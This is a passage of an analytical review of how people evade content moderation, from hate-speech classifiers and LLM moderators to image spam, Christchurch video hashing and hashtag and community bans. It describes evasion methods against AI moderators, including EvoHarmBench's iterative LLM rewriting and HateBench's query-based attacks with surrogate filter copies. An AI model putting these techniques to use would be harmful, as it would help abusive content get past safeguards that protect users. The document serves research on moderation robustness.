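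*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. It adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because they don't use the Latin alphabet. A filter that catches disguised text in English may not catch it in Mandarin.

Perspective improved "in leaps and bounds" after early criticism, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). That criticism was largely about false positives. Comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender had scored too high for toxicity, because most of the training comments containing those words were toxic. After Perspective was updated again in 2022, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote a new set of difficult examples for *Critical Perspectives* (2023) and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

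*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), the latest retest, repeats HateBench, a 2025 benchmark by Shen and colleagues that uses hateful posts written by language models. In one part, attack software looks for changes that will get 120 posts past filters that had flagged them. Perspective did about as badly as in the original benchmark, with attack success rates within roughly one percentage point. A newer OpenAI filter did only about five points better than the one it replaced. Even the least effective attack, which changes individual characters, got 71% of the posts past the newer filter. The researchers checked a small sample of the altered posts by hand and judged 80% of the sample to be as hateful as before.

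Becker and colleagues also found that the original benchmark had slightly overstated the problem. Shen and colleagues had selected the posts with a lower threshold than the one they used in the test, so one filter already let through six of the 120 before the software changed them. On a fresh sample, the attacks succeeded about six percentage points less often. That difference is as large as the improvement from OpenAI's new filter, so small differences between tests of this kind don't mean much.

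Perspective was easy to fool in the month it launched and still is nine years later, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that filters become less effective over time.

### Homophones on Sina Weibo

Those tests all studied filters in isolation. In 2015, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tested disguised wording on a live platform, the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, whose operator deletes politically sensitive posts. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace a sensitive word with characters that sound the same, and readers can recover the word by sounding out the replacement. Political activists were already doing this to avoid keyword lists, according to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022).

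The researchers wrote a program to do this automatically. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a later study of Weibo users, describes the program as non-deterministic. The same word can come out differently each time, so censors have no fixed spelling to add to a keyword list. The program also produced many false positives, which made it hard for censors to find the banned conversations. Blocking "accountant" would also produce false positives.

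*Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) reports that the altered posts could stay online for longer, but its summary of the experiment doesn't include how much longer. On Weibo, about 30% of removals took place within 30 minutes of posting and about 90% within a day, according to research cited in *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (2014), so even a few extra hours might give a post much of the audience it would have had without removal.

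Laboratory tests record only whether a filter catches a post at first sight, so they miss the difference between a post that is removed later and one that is never removed. A post that stays up for an afternoon is a partial success for both the user and the censor. The censor also has to do extra work, even if every post eventually comes down. But the experiment can't show how Weibo would have responded if large numbers of people had used the program. It might have accepted more false positives, or punished the accounts instead of trying to block the words.

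### Whether language models can read the codes

A large language model has seen a lot of informal writing, so it might recognise a homophone that isn't on any list. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested this on Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. In the title's example, *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, and *bao* can mean "newspaper". A Chinese reader can work out the warning, while a restaurant owner who relies on translation software sees nonsense.

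Such codes are rare. The researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found 19 (0.35%) that used one. To get more, they searched a larger collection for known codes, added any new ones they found to the list, and searched again until they found no more. The final set had 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded.

Three larger models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.78 at spotting the coded reviews. Two small models that anyone can download scored 0.56 and 0.46. Gemini found the most, 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong. If it made errors at the same rate on ordinary reviews, with only 0.35% of them coded, about one flag in twenty would be right. This rough estimate may be too low, because the dataset contains many uncoded reviews that look like coded ones.

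Wan and colleagues also asked the models to guess how many stars each reviewer had given. All five made larger errors on coded reviews than on plain ones. GPT-5-mini's average squared error was 0.52 on plain reviews and 0.68 on coded ones, but fell to 0.55 after the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings. So the codes seem to account for most of the increase.

These results probably overstate how well the models perform. The researchers could find only codes that resembled something already on their list, and the reviews date from 2022 or earlier, so some of the codes may have been in the models' training data. Of the 184 codes in the dataset, 111 appear only once, which suggests that many more exist outside it.

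Firoozfar and colleagues, who found that a fuller description of coding techniques helped language models detect English codes, also tested language models on 800 of these Chinese reviews, about half of which were coded. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek V4 classified 55% correctly and GPT-5.4 58%, not much better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 72% correctly. Adding the description raised the figures to 63%, 70% and 81%, even though the researchers had developed it mostly for English and hadn't adapted it for Chinese.

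In the English posts, the description helped most with codes that follow a fixed rule, such as numbers standing for letters. GPT-5.4 detected 59% of the posts containing these codes with the plain prompt and 95% with the description. Incomplete descriptions could reduce accuracy. The researchers also tried four schemes from earlier studies, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with no scheme.

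The description improved detection, but when GPT-5.4 marked individual expressions as coded, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 79% with the plain prompt. Firoozfar and colleagues consider this acceptable for a first screening but not for automatic enforcement. Still, an operator can rewrite a prompt much faster than it can collect and label thousands of new posts, so LLM moderators may be easier to keep up to date than older classifiers.

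### EvoHarmBench

HateCheck and the coded-language benchmarks give each model a fixed set of texts to judge. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the writer can see the result and try again. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts had passed the platforms' moderation, but users later reported them. They cover advertising that lures people elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

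The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and similar disguises. For each group, one language model rewrote the posts according to a shared strategy. The LLM moderator under test then judged each rewrite and gave a short reason. Another model compared the rewrite with the original and rated from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survived. A third model studied the results and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it raised the group's score. The process ran for twelve rounds. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator passed it and its rating was at least 3.

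The researchers also gave each moderator the original posts. The table shows both results for the seven large models they treated as state of the art.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
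| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The one-shot test ranked the models in roughly the same order as the multi-round test, but it made them all look much safer than they were against someone who could try again. Attackers' success rate rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off.

The type of content also mattered. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate was 62.5% for abuse, about 90% for gambling and fraud and almost 92% for pornography. The researchers think writers have more room for coded wording in the last two categories. The moderators' instructions for both already included a warning to look out for homophones and other coded expressions, so such a warning isn't enough by itself.

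Six smaller models had an average success rate of 91.2%. Three were standard models, and the other three were copies that the researchers trained further on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful. The extra training lowered the success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and made the other two slightly worse.

### What the 80% figure measures

The 80.3% average is believable for the test that Jian and colleagues set up, but it may make LLM moderators look less effective than they would be on an ordinary platform. The test differs from one in several ways, most of which favour the evader.

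The starting posts had already escaped moderation once, so the 38.4% in the table isn't the share of all harmful posts that these models would miss. The models caught more than 60% of posts that had slipped past the platforms' own checks, which could even count in their favour. That reading is a little generous, because the researchers had used a language model to pick out posts that showed signs of evasion, which may have removed the disguises that language models find hardest. They also didn't measure false positives, so the test can't show how many harmless posts the models would have blocked.

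The evader could also query the filter as often as it liked. A group contained about 22 posts on average, so over twelve rounds the strategy for each group drew on more than 260 verdicts, each with a written reason. Most social media users could not do nearly that much testing. Most of the methods in Becker and colleagues' attack software also needed more than 100 queries for each post. To get around this, Becker and colleagues trained their own copies of the filters, which agreed with the originals on 92% to 95% of posts, and tested changes on the copies. But they had trained these on thousands of examples, and the copies of two of the filters became less useful with fewer. An evader could get that many verdicts from a public scoring service, but normally not from a social media platform.

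Jian and colleagues also gave rewrites developed against one model to another without further changes, which is closer to a user copying a trick from somebody else. Among GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 49% and 55% of these rewrites got through. The three models missed about 35% of the original posts and about 75% of the rewrites developed against them, so a little under half of the increase carried over to a moderator that the evader had never tested.

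The rewriting model made a surprisingly large difference. The researchers' usual choice, a DeepSeek model, succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, succeeded 39.9% of the time, hardly more than the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time, mostly because it refused the task, produced harmless text or added warnings. The 80% figure therefore applies to a capable rewriter that complies with the task. People who write these posts for a living may well be as good, but the study didn't compare the software with them.

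Readability is harder to judge. The model that scored it saw the original next to the rewrite, and the rewriting model's first instructions asked for text that a person who had seen the original would understand. Real readers don't see the original. Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, and they judged that 81% still conveyed the harmful meaning. These people also recognised many rewrites that the model had scored as unreadable, so the researchers call their figure a lower bound. That bound would hold for readers who know what they are looking for, but a stranger scrolling past might understand much less. Fillies and colleagues' experiment suggested that disguise often makes text harder to understand before it defeats the filter.

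The moderators had instructions to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient, as many platforms would want. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied with and without rewriting, so leniency can't explain the whole gap. It could still explain part of it, because a disguise is meant to make the evidence look insufficient and so can lower a lenient moderator's detection rate more than a strict one's.

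The moderators never changed during the twelve rounds, and this is the condition that matters most for durability. The small models' extra training doesn't make up for this, because it used ordinary platform posts and not the rewrites that were getting past them. Lowd and Meek trained their spam filters on the disguised messages and recovered all of the lost performance. Gröndahl and colleagues recovered only part of theirs when they trained on altered hate speech. Jian and colleagues' result suggests how quickly an operator would have to react, since the evader made most of its progress in the first few rounds. An operator that needs months to label new examples would be far too slow for an evader like this one, but one that can rewrite a prompt the same day might be fast enough.

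## Incidents with words in pictures and altered video

In EvoHarmBench, the evader could keep trying but the moderator never changed, whereas the operator of a live service reacts. Reports of real incidents are useful for learning how quickly and in what order each side acted, and what the operator did in response. They are a poor guide to how common successful evasion is, because they leave out posts that get through unnoticed.

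### Why a picture gets past a text filter

A photo of a handwritten card is stored as a grid of coloured dots, so a text filter has no characters to check. One remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the letters in a picture into characters. The other is hash matching, which compares the fingerprints of files regardless of their meaning. The strictest fingerprints change completely if a single dot changes, so platforms also use fingerprints that tolerate small differences.

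A simple image-matching method shrinks each picture to an 8 by 8 grid and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Two pictures count as a match if, say, no more than ten of the 64 digits differ. Brightening the whole picture changes hardly any digits, but filming it from a screen at an angle shifts its contents into different squares and can change dozens. Allowing twenty differences instead of ten catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, the same trade-off as in setting a classifier's threshold.

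### Image spam

Email spammers started putting adverts into pictures on a large scale in the mid-2000s. The security company IronPort found that image spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 12% in June 2006, according to InternetNews' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006). Another company, CipherTrust, put it at 15%. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimated that the share peaked at nearly 52% in January 2007. IBM put it at more than 40% for that winter. Each company counted only the mail it saw, so the exact percentages matter less than the speed of the rise.

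Filter makers responded by matching pictures' fingerprints and using software to read the words in them. The spammers then varied each picture slightly so that its fingerprint no longer matched, and distorted the lettering so that people could read it but software struggled to.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much text recognition helped SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, catch spam with words in pictures. SpamAssassin adds up the scores from many separate rules and labels a message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5. A text recognition add-on contributes 3 points if it finds a suspicious keyword in an attached picture. The researchers took 1,779 spam emails from their own inboxes and replaced the pictures with artificial ones, which they distorted in three ways, each at ten levels. The add-on recognised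 every undistorted picture. At the highest level, which the researchers judged still readable for people, it recognised about 66% of the pictures distorted in one way and none of those distorted in the other two.

With all its other checks switched on, the filter did much better, catching between 75% and 90% of the most distorted spam, because it also used information such as where a message came from. The researchers then tested SpamAssassin on the original emails with their real pictures, plus 253 others with more than one picture each. The table shows the share of spam it caught.

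| Other checks in use | Without text recognition | With text recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic rules and internet checks, such as lists of known spam senders | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Basic rules and a classifier for the email's text | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of them | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The add-on recognised only about 25% of the real spam, and the full filter would have caught three-quarters of that anyway. Still, the add-on stopped almost a third of the messages that would otherwise have got through. The study measured only how much spam the filter caught, so it doesn't show how many legitimate emails with pictures the add-on would have blocked. Biggio and colleagues recommended that filters look for signs of distortion instead of trying to read the distorted words, so that the disguise itself would count as evidence of spam. They also pointed out that some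 spammers can't use heavy distortion, because an email that pretends to come from a bank, for example, has to look clean.

Image spam declined about as quickly as it had risen. Symantec estimated that its share of all spam fell to 37% in March 2007, 27% in April, 16% in May, 14.5% in June and 8% about a year after the peak, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*. Doug Bowers of Symantec thought that spammers "gave up" on pictures as filters got better, InternetNews' *Spammers Go Old School as Gimmicks Fail* reports. In techpartner.news' *The end of image spam*, Bradley Anstis of Marshal, another security company, called better filters a possible reason for the decline but said it was hard to tell whether the technique was finished.

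Anstis also noted that total spam hadn't dropped. In June 2007, about 65% of the email that Symantec processed was spam, about the same as in earlier months. Spammers had started linking to pictures on ordinary hosting sites and attaching PDF files. One run of PDF spam targeted more than 30 million people in ten days that June. eWeek reports that PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of all spam but fell below 1% by the end of August.

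The 65% counts the spam that Symantec's filters identified on arrival, not how much people saw. Although spammers appear to have switched almost completely from one form to another, they could have sent the same amount and reached far fewer readers. The sequence also fits badly with the idea that filters only get worse, since image spam did best when it was new and PDF spam lasted only about three months.

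Image spam later returned. IBM recorded peaks of 13.5% of all spam in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009, and another wave in December 2013. The 2013 spammers sent the same picture unchanged for six days on average, which even a strict fingerprint would catch. IBM guessed that they thought filters were no longer prepared for image spam after a gap of nearly five years. If that's right, a defence can become less effective just because its operator stops maintaining it.

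### Rosetta and QAnon

Facebook (now Meta) faced the same problem with far more pictures. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes the text recognition system that the company built for pictures on its platforms. One model finds the rectangles in a picture that probably contain words, and another transcribes each rectangle. The second model predicts characters one by one without a dictionary, so it can transcribe words that weren't in its training data. A system limited to dictionary words would fail on evasive spellings such as "seggs".

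Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018), a post on its engineering blog, describes a system that extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day. To save computing power, a simpler model first estimated whether a picture contained text. Other classifiers then checked the transcribed words against the rules. Facebook therefore acted on a rule-breaking picture only if four steps in a row worked. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each step worked 95% of the time and errors were independent, all four would work about 81% of the time.

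The post listed distorted text among the system's remaining challenges and said that people who put spam and other banned text into pictures kept adapting. Partly for this reason, Facebook had built software that generates artificial training pictures, so that it didn't have to wait for people to label new ones.

Facebook published the post on 11 September 2018. Masters of Media's *Facebook's Rosetta* (2018), a student blog post from the University of Amsterdam, lists a *Wired* article from 18 September headlined "QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI". QAnon is a conspiracy theory built around anonymous posts by someone called Q, who claimed to have inside knowledge of a war between Donald Trump and a secret "deep state". Rothschild (2021), in *How memes became the main language of QAnon*, an extract from a book about the movement, writes that some of Q's posts in 2018 pointed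 out Facebook's software, and that followers tried to defeat it by altering the lettering and the pictures. He doesn't say whether this worked.

Whether platforms should publish such details is debatable. Evasion started within about a week of the post, which had named distorted text as a weak point, and that is a reason for secrecy. But without some account of how the system works, nobody outside the company can judge its claims or notice its mistakes.

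The details probably gave Q's followers little help. According to Rothschild, Q was already urging them to spread memes to get around censorship in January 2018, eight months before the post. Email spammers had been distorting lettering for more than a decade. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments also suggest that being able to test a filter helps an evader a great deal, and anyone on Facebook could post a picture and see whether it stayed up. Publishing thresholds or keyword lists would be riskier, because people would no longer need to work them out by testing.

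Facebook announced a ban on QAnon in October 2020. First Draft's *How QAnon content endures on social media through visuals and code words* reports that, by the company's own count that month, it took down about 18,700 Instagram accounts, 5,600 groups and 1,700 pages. The Markup's *Targeting Trump Fans, QAnon Ad Slips Through Facebook's Filters* (2020) reports that Facebook accepted a paid advert days after the announcement. The advert showed Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character associated with the far right, and invited people to "Connect with Cue". "Cue" sounds like "Q" but is an ordinary English word, so Facebook couldn't have blocked it without blocking harmless adverts. A man behind the page that ran the advert told The Markup that getting through was "pure luck", which suggests he expected to be caught.

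Other supporters used memes, screenshots and videos, according to First Draft. A German page with more than 61,000 followers posted a picture of a white rabbit with a slogan and the name of a channel on the messaging app Telegram. The post combined two kinds of displacement by putting words into an image and directing readers to another service. These examples show which methods people used after the ban, but not how many other adverts and memes Facebook stopped.

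### Memes that software can read but not understand

Even a perfect transcription wouldn't be enough to decide whether a meme breaks a rule, because the meaning can depend on the picture and the words together. "Look who's finally home" is friendly over a photo of a soldier hugging her children and cruel over a photo of a grave. A filter that checks only the transcription has to treat both memes the same way.

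In 2020, Facebook researchers released Hateful Memes, a benchmark of about 10,000 memes that tests whether models can detect hate that depends on the picture and caption together. The researchers paired many of the hateful memes with harmless versions that differ only in the picture or only in the caption, so a model can't do well using just one of them. People classified about 85% of the memes correctly, while the best model the researchers tested got about 65%.

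Newer multimodal models take in pictures and text together, so they have no separate transcription step that can fail, but they still seem to struggle with the meaning. Summarising recent benchmarks in 2026, Becker and colleagues write that detecting hate in memes "remains difficult for current multimodal LLMs". The claim is one sentence in a survey of related work, without figures, and their own experiments used only text. The problem therefore seems to have outlasted the models of 2020, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the gap remains. Tests on ordinary memes also don't show how well a model handles altered ones, because a model that understands a clean meme may still miss one that somebody has changed to confuse it.

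### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), written by a Facebook vice president, describes what followed. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported the video. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after it had been viewed about 4,000 times. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

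Facebook's classifiers had missed the original video. According to Rosen, they needed thousands of examples to learn from, and few such videos existed. Making the classifiers more sensitive would have risked flagging many live-streamed video games, and reviewers might then have overlooked a real attack.

Once Facebook had the video, it could use fingerprints to find copies. It banned every copy, even those in news reports or posts condemning the attack, so the software didn't have to determine why someone was sharing it. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down about 300,000 after people had posted them.

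The fingerprints therefore stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook found. The true share was lower if Facebook missed some copies. If it missed another 300,000, for example, the share was 67%. The count also includes repeated attempts by the same people, who may have kept uploading new versions until one got through. Facebook didn't say how many views the 300,000 copies that got through had before it removed them, which would be the best measure of the harm they did.

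The copies got past the fingerprints because they varied so much, with Facebook finding more than 800 visually distinct versions. A core group kept uploading versions edited to avoid detection, but many other people made matching harder without meaning to, by filming a television or recording their computer screen. Some websites also re-cut the video to attract visitors. Many copies showed a browser toolbar, much like the menu bar in Meta's later example of a screenshot that a strict matching system misses. Rosen doesn't estimate how many versions were made to avoid detection, so the 800 can't be read as a count of evasion attempts.

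On average, each known version had nearly 1,900 known copies. Most people were evidently passing on a version that someone else had made, so fingerprinting a new version could block many later uploads. On the day of the attack, Facebook also started matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed. It used experimental technology that it was already developing, and an operator starting from nothing could hardly have reacted that fast.

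Facebook then shared the fingerprints through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group whose members use it to exchange fingerprints of terrorist material. In *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a Facebook lawyer writes that the company had shared more than 800 distinct videos there, along with web addresses and an explanation of how it was enforcing its rules. Other members could then recognise an edited version the first time someone uploaded it to their services, instead of each having to discover it separately.

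Sharing fingerprints should reduce displacement between the members' services, but neither Facebook post gives the number of uploads it helped other companies block. A shared database also has no effect on a service that doesn't use it, and people could still edit the video again. Rosen wrote that Facebook was also experimenting with sharing web addresses systematically. That would help when people post only a link to the video on an outside site.

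By Facebook's own later count, it took down 4.5 million items connected with the shootings, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The research group still found copies of the video on Facebook a year later. It is hard to say how much the fingerprints had missed without knowing how many copies there were or how many people had watched them.

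## What happened after hashtags and communities were banned

Reports of incidents rarely show how much banned activity there would have been if a platform had done nothing. Before-and-after studies come closer to showing this by counting posts, users or hateful words before and after a restriction. The better studies also compare the change with that in a similar group the restriction didn't affect. Most studies have looked only at the platform that imposed the restriction, so they can't measure how much activity moved to other platforms.

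### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In early 2012, journalists criticised Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest for hosting posts that presented eating disorders as a way of life instead of an illness, which researchers call pro-eating disorder content. By May, all three companies had announced measures against it. Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags. For others, it showed a warning and links to sources of help before the results. People could still post under both kinds of hashtag.

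*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied about 2.5 million pro-eating disorder posts from 2011 to 2014. It found 672 lexical variants of 17 tags that Instagram had restricted, or about 40 per tag. One tag had 107 variants, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, a press release from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university.

The variants also grew more distorted over time. As a harmless example, gardeners whose tag had stopped working might start with "gardning" and end up with something like "gaardnyng". Perhaps Instagram restricted the simpler variants too, or perhaps people were outdoing each other. Fewer strangers would guess the later spellings.

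Use of the tags that Instagram had removed from search fell by 52% on average. People could still type them, but had less reason to because the tags no longer led anyone to their posts. The variants drew about 70% fewer posts on average than the original tags, so they didn't make up for the drop, but a few grew far larger than the tags they came from. Use of the tags that only carried a warning rose by 22%.

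Posts under the variants received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals, and their tags referred more often to self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that a search now turned up dozens of similar tags, which gave people more to look at and respond to.

The numbers don't support the claim in Georgia Tech's headline that the ban "makes it worse". The 15% to 30% is a difference in reactions per post, not in the number of people taking part. A smaller, more enthusiastic audience could produce that difference. If the variants had 30 posts for every 100 under the original tags, and each post got 30% more likes, the variants would have received 39 likes for every 100 under the originals.

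The increase in self-harm content is more worrying, but it has two possible explanations. The ban may have pushed people into a harsher environment that made them worse. Or it may have discouraged the mildly interested, leaving the people who were already the most unwell and the most willing to learn new spellings. The average post would then be more disturbing even if no one had changed. Chancellor and colleagues compared groups of tags, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

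There was also no control group, which matters a lot because Instagram grew from about 30 million users when it announced the restrictions in April 2012 to about 300 million by the end of 2014. If pro-eating disorder posting would otherwise have grown at anything like that rate, the 22% rise under the tags with warnings could be a fall relative to what would have happened without the warnings, and the 52% drop would understate the effect of the search ban. But hashtags also go out of fashion on their own, which may explain some of the 52% drop.

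The tags with warnings are the study's closest equivalent to a comparison group. Their use went up while use of the banned tags went down, which suggests that removing search results discourages people more than a warning does. The comparison doesn't prove it, because Instagram chose which tags to ban and presumably picked the ones it thought were worst.

The researchers would have preferred Instagram to leave the tags searchable, link to help organisations on the results page and suggest recovery-related searches, according to Georgia Tech. They didn't test this approach. Instagram was already using a version of it, and the 22% rise under that version is not encouraging, although a warning can help someone without reducing the number of posts.

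### Posts without hashtags

Counting hashtags misses people who have stopped using them, so Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, looked for pro-eating disorder accounts through users' profile text and the platforms' recommendations. She read 1,612 posts from 74 public Instagram accounts and 1,000 posts from 50 Tumblr blogs. Only 561 of the Instagram posts (35%) and 218 of the Tumblr posts (22%) had hashtags.

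Users recognised each other by other signs, such as profile details, shared routines and a particular style of photograph. Many of these signs also appear on ordinary fitness accounts, and Gerrard writes that it took her a long time to learn to read them. A moderator with a few seconds per post would have little chance of recognising them. Some users wrote in their profiles that they did not promote anything, which Gerrard interprets as a message to moderators. Others told followers about a back-up account in case the platform closed the main one.

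These figures don't show that the bans caused people to abandon hashtags. Gerrard collected the posts years after 2012 and had no earlier ones to compare them with, so most posts in these communities may never have had tags. Her search method may also have favoured accounts that rely on their profiles to be found. But the study still weakens any conclusion based on tags alone. If two-thirds or more of the relevant posts carry no hashtag, a 52% fall in the use of banned tags could partly reflect people who kept posting the same things without tags.

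The content could spread without evasion because the companies' systems recommended it even while the companies restricted searches for it. Gerrard posted nothing and followed no users, but after she saved some posts on Instagram and followed some topics on Tumblr, both platforms recommended more of the same. Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost daily.

Gerrard concludes that blanket hashtag bans "do not work", but suggests that they may be meant for newcomers. A curious person who doesn't know anybody in the community depends on search, which a ban blocks, while existing members don't search for the banned tag and so never notice the ban. This is the pattern that friction would produce, with the least committed people affected most. It's a reasonable guess, but Gerrard didn't study newcomers, so she has no evidence about the group for whom the bans may work best. She also doesn't regard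 these communities as simply harmful, because people use them for support that they have trouble finding elsewhere.

### #SkinnyTok

TikTok faced a similar problem in 2025 with #SkinnyTok, a hashtag for videos that promoted extreme thinness. France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, raised it with the European Commission. In a statement on 2 June, TikTok said it had blocked search results for the tag, according to Tubefilter (2025). More than half a million posts had used the hashtag by then, according to TRT World's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after French pressure amid rising alarm*. Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reports that people who search for the tag now see a link to an eating disorder charity instead of results.

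Nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after measurement of this restriction. TRT World reported that harmful content kept circulating under variations of the tag, but gave no numbers. Little (2026), in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, described an account to which TikTok still recommended such videos after the block. Little works for Media Matters, an American campaign group that monitors the media. One account can show that recommendations still included this material, but not whether they included more or less of it than before.

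TikTok used to publicly show the total views for each hashtag's videos, but it has removed that figure, according to *TikTok removes views from hashtags* by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. With view counts for #SkinnyTok and its main variants from before and after June 2025, a researcher could have roughly estimated how much of the audience moved to the variants.

The available measurements concern TikTok more generally. Purdue University's *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder* describes a student project in which an innocent-looking coded hashtag appeared 383 times, making it the fourth most common tag in the sample. So some codes are widely used, but because the sample was chosen for its connection with eating disorders, it can't show what share of all eating disorder videos carry them.

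*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how little of the material a word list would catch. The researchers ran test accounts in three European countries, including France and Italy, searched for harmful topics, and checked the caption and transcript of each resulting video against a list of 21 harm-related keywords for that country. Only 20% to 25% of the videos contained a keyword. In ordinary scrolling before and after the searches, the share was 0% to 2%.

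Not all of the other 75% to 80% were evading a filter. Some were presumably harmless, and others may have shown the words in the picture instead. In the part of the audit that included the searches, only 30% to 39% of the videos were in the country's own language, so a word list written for one country could easily miss many of the others. Still, the result suggests that deleting posts with listed words would leave most of what such a search returns.

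Blocking the search itself is a blunter measure, but it is better in one respect because it cuts off all the results, whatever their captions contain. Users can still try a related term. Brooke Erin Duffy, a social media researcher at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that people always develop a workaround when a platform acts against a hashtag, and that much of the content falls into grey zones. For example, a video of everything someone ate in a day may show a balanced diet or a dangerously small one. Restricting the whole genre would block many ordinary cooking videos. If a platform judged each video instead, it would have to decide how little food is too little.

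It's equally hard to say whether bans on one platform send people to another. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, which reviews the research, describes harmful content as having "migrated" from Instagram and Facebook to TikTok. Moderation may have pushed it there, or young people may simply have brought their interests with them when they took up a new app. The content analyses behind the claim weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

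### Closing a community

Platforms can also ban a whole community, such as a discussion forum with its own members and moderators. Unlike a filter, which scores each post by its content, a ban removes everything in the community, including harmless posts. Members can't get around it by respelling words. They have to regroup in another forum, create new accounts or move to another website, all of which take more effort, so bans on communities could work even if filters don't.

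The best-known cases are on Reddit, a website with many thousands of forums called subreddits. In June 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers where members posted pictures of fat people to mock them. In August, it banned a smaller forum devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments to study what the members did next.

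The researchers first built lists of hateful words characteristic of each forum. They then compared the forums' former members with similar Reddit users who had not been members, and the forums those members moved to with similar forums they had not moved to. The control groups address the problem in the Instagram study, because a change that affected all of Reddit would show up in the control groups too.

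More of the members' accounts than expected stopped posting on Reddit. Those that stayed used the listed words at least 80% less. Many moved to other subreddits, but hate speech there didn't rise significantly. The researchers concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit and hadn't moved the problem to those subreddits.

The ban worked for Reddit, but the study can't show whether it worked beyond the site. Critics of the ban had mainly predicted displacement within Reddit, and the researchers found little. They couldn't follow people who left. Some members went to Voat, a rival site with looser rules, and the researchers acknowledged that Reddit may have passed the problem on to other sites. An account that fell silent might also have belonged to someone who had opened a new one.

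Another weakness is that the word lists came from posts members had written before the ban, so they would miss codes invented afterwards. If members disguised any of their hateful talk, the 80% fall in known words is the most it could have declined. Still, disguised posts would achieve little if nobody else on the site noticed or responded to them, and the receiving forums would probably have shown some sign of them.

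A later and much larger ban had weaker effects. On 29 June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 million comments by about 17,000 affected users over 14 months. Of these users, 15.6% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, according to automated scores, but about 5% of users became over 70% more toxic than before.

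The 6.6% and the 80% measure different things. A general toxicity score responds to any rude comment in any forum, so it changes less when a person gives up one kind of abuse. The words that Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted were closely tied to the forums Reddit had closed, so members had fewer occasions to use them afterward. The average in the later study can also mislead, because a small group who become much angrier after a ban may matter more than the mild improvement in everybody else, depending on what they go on to do.

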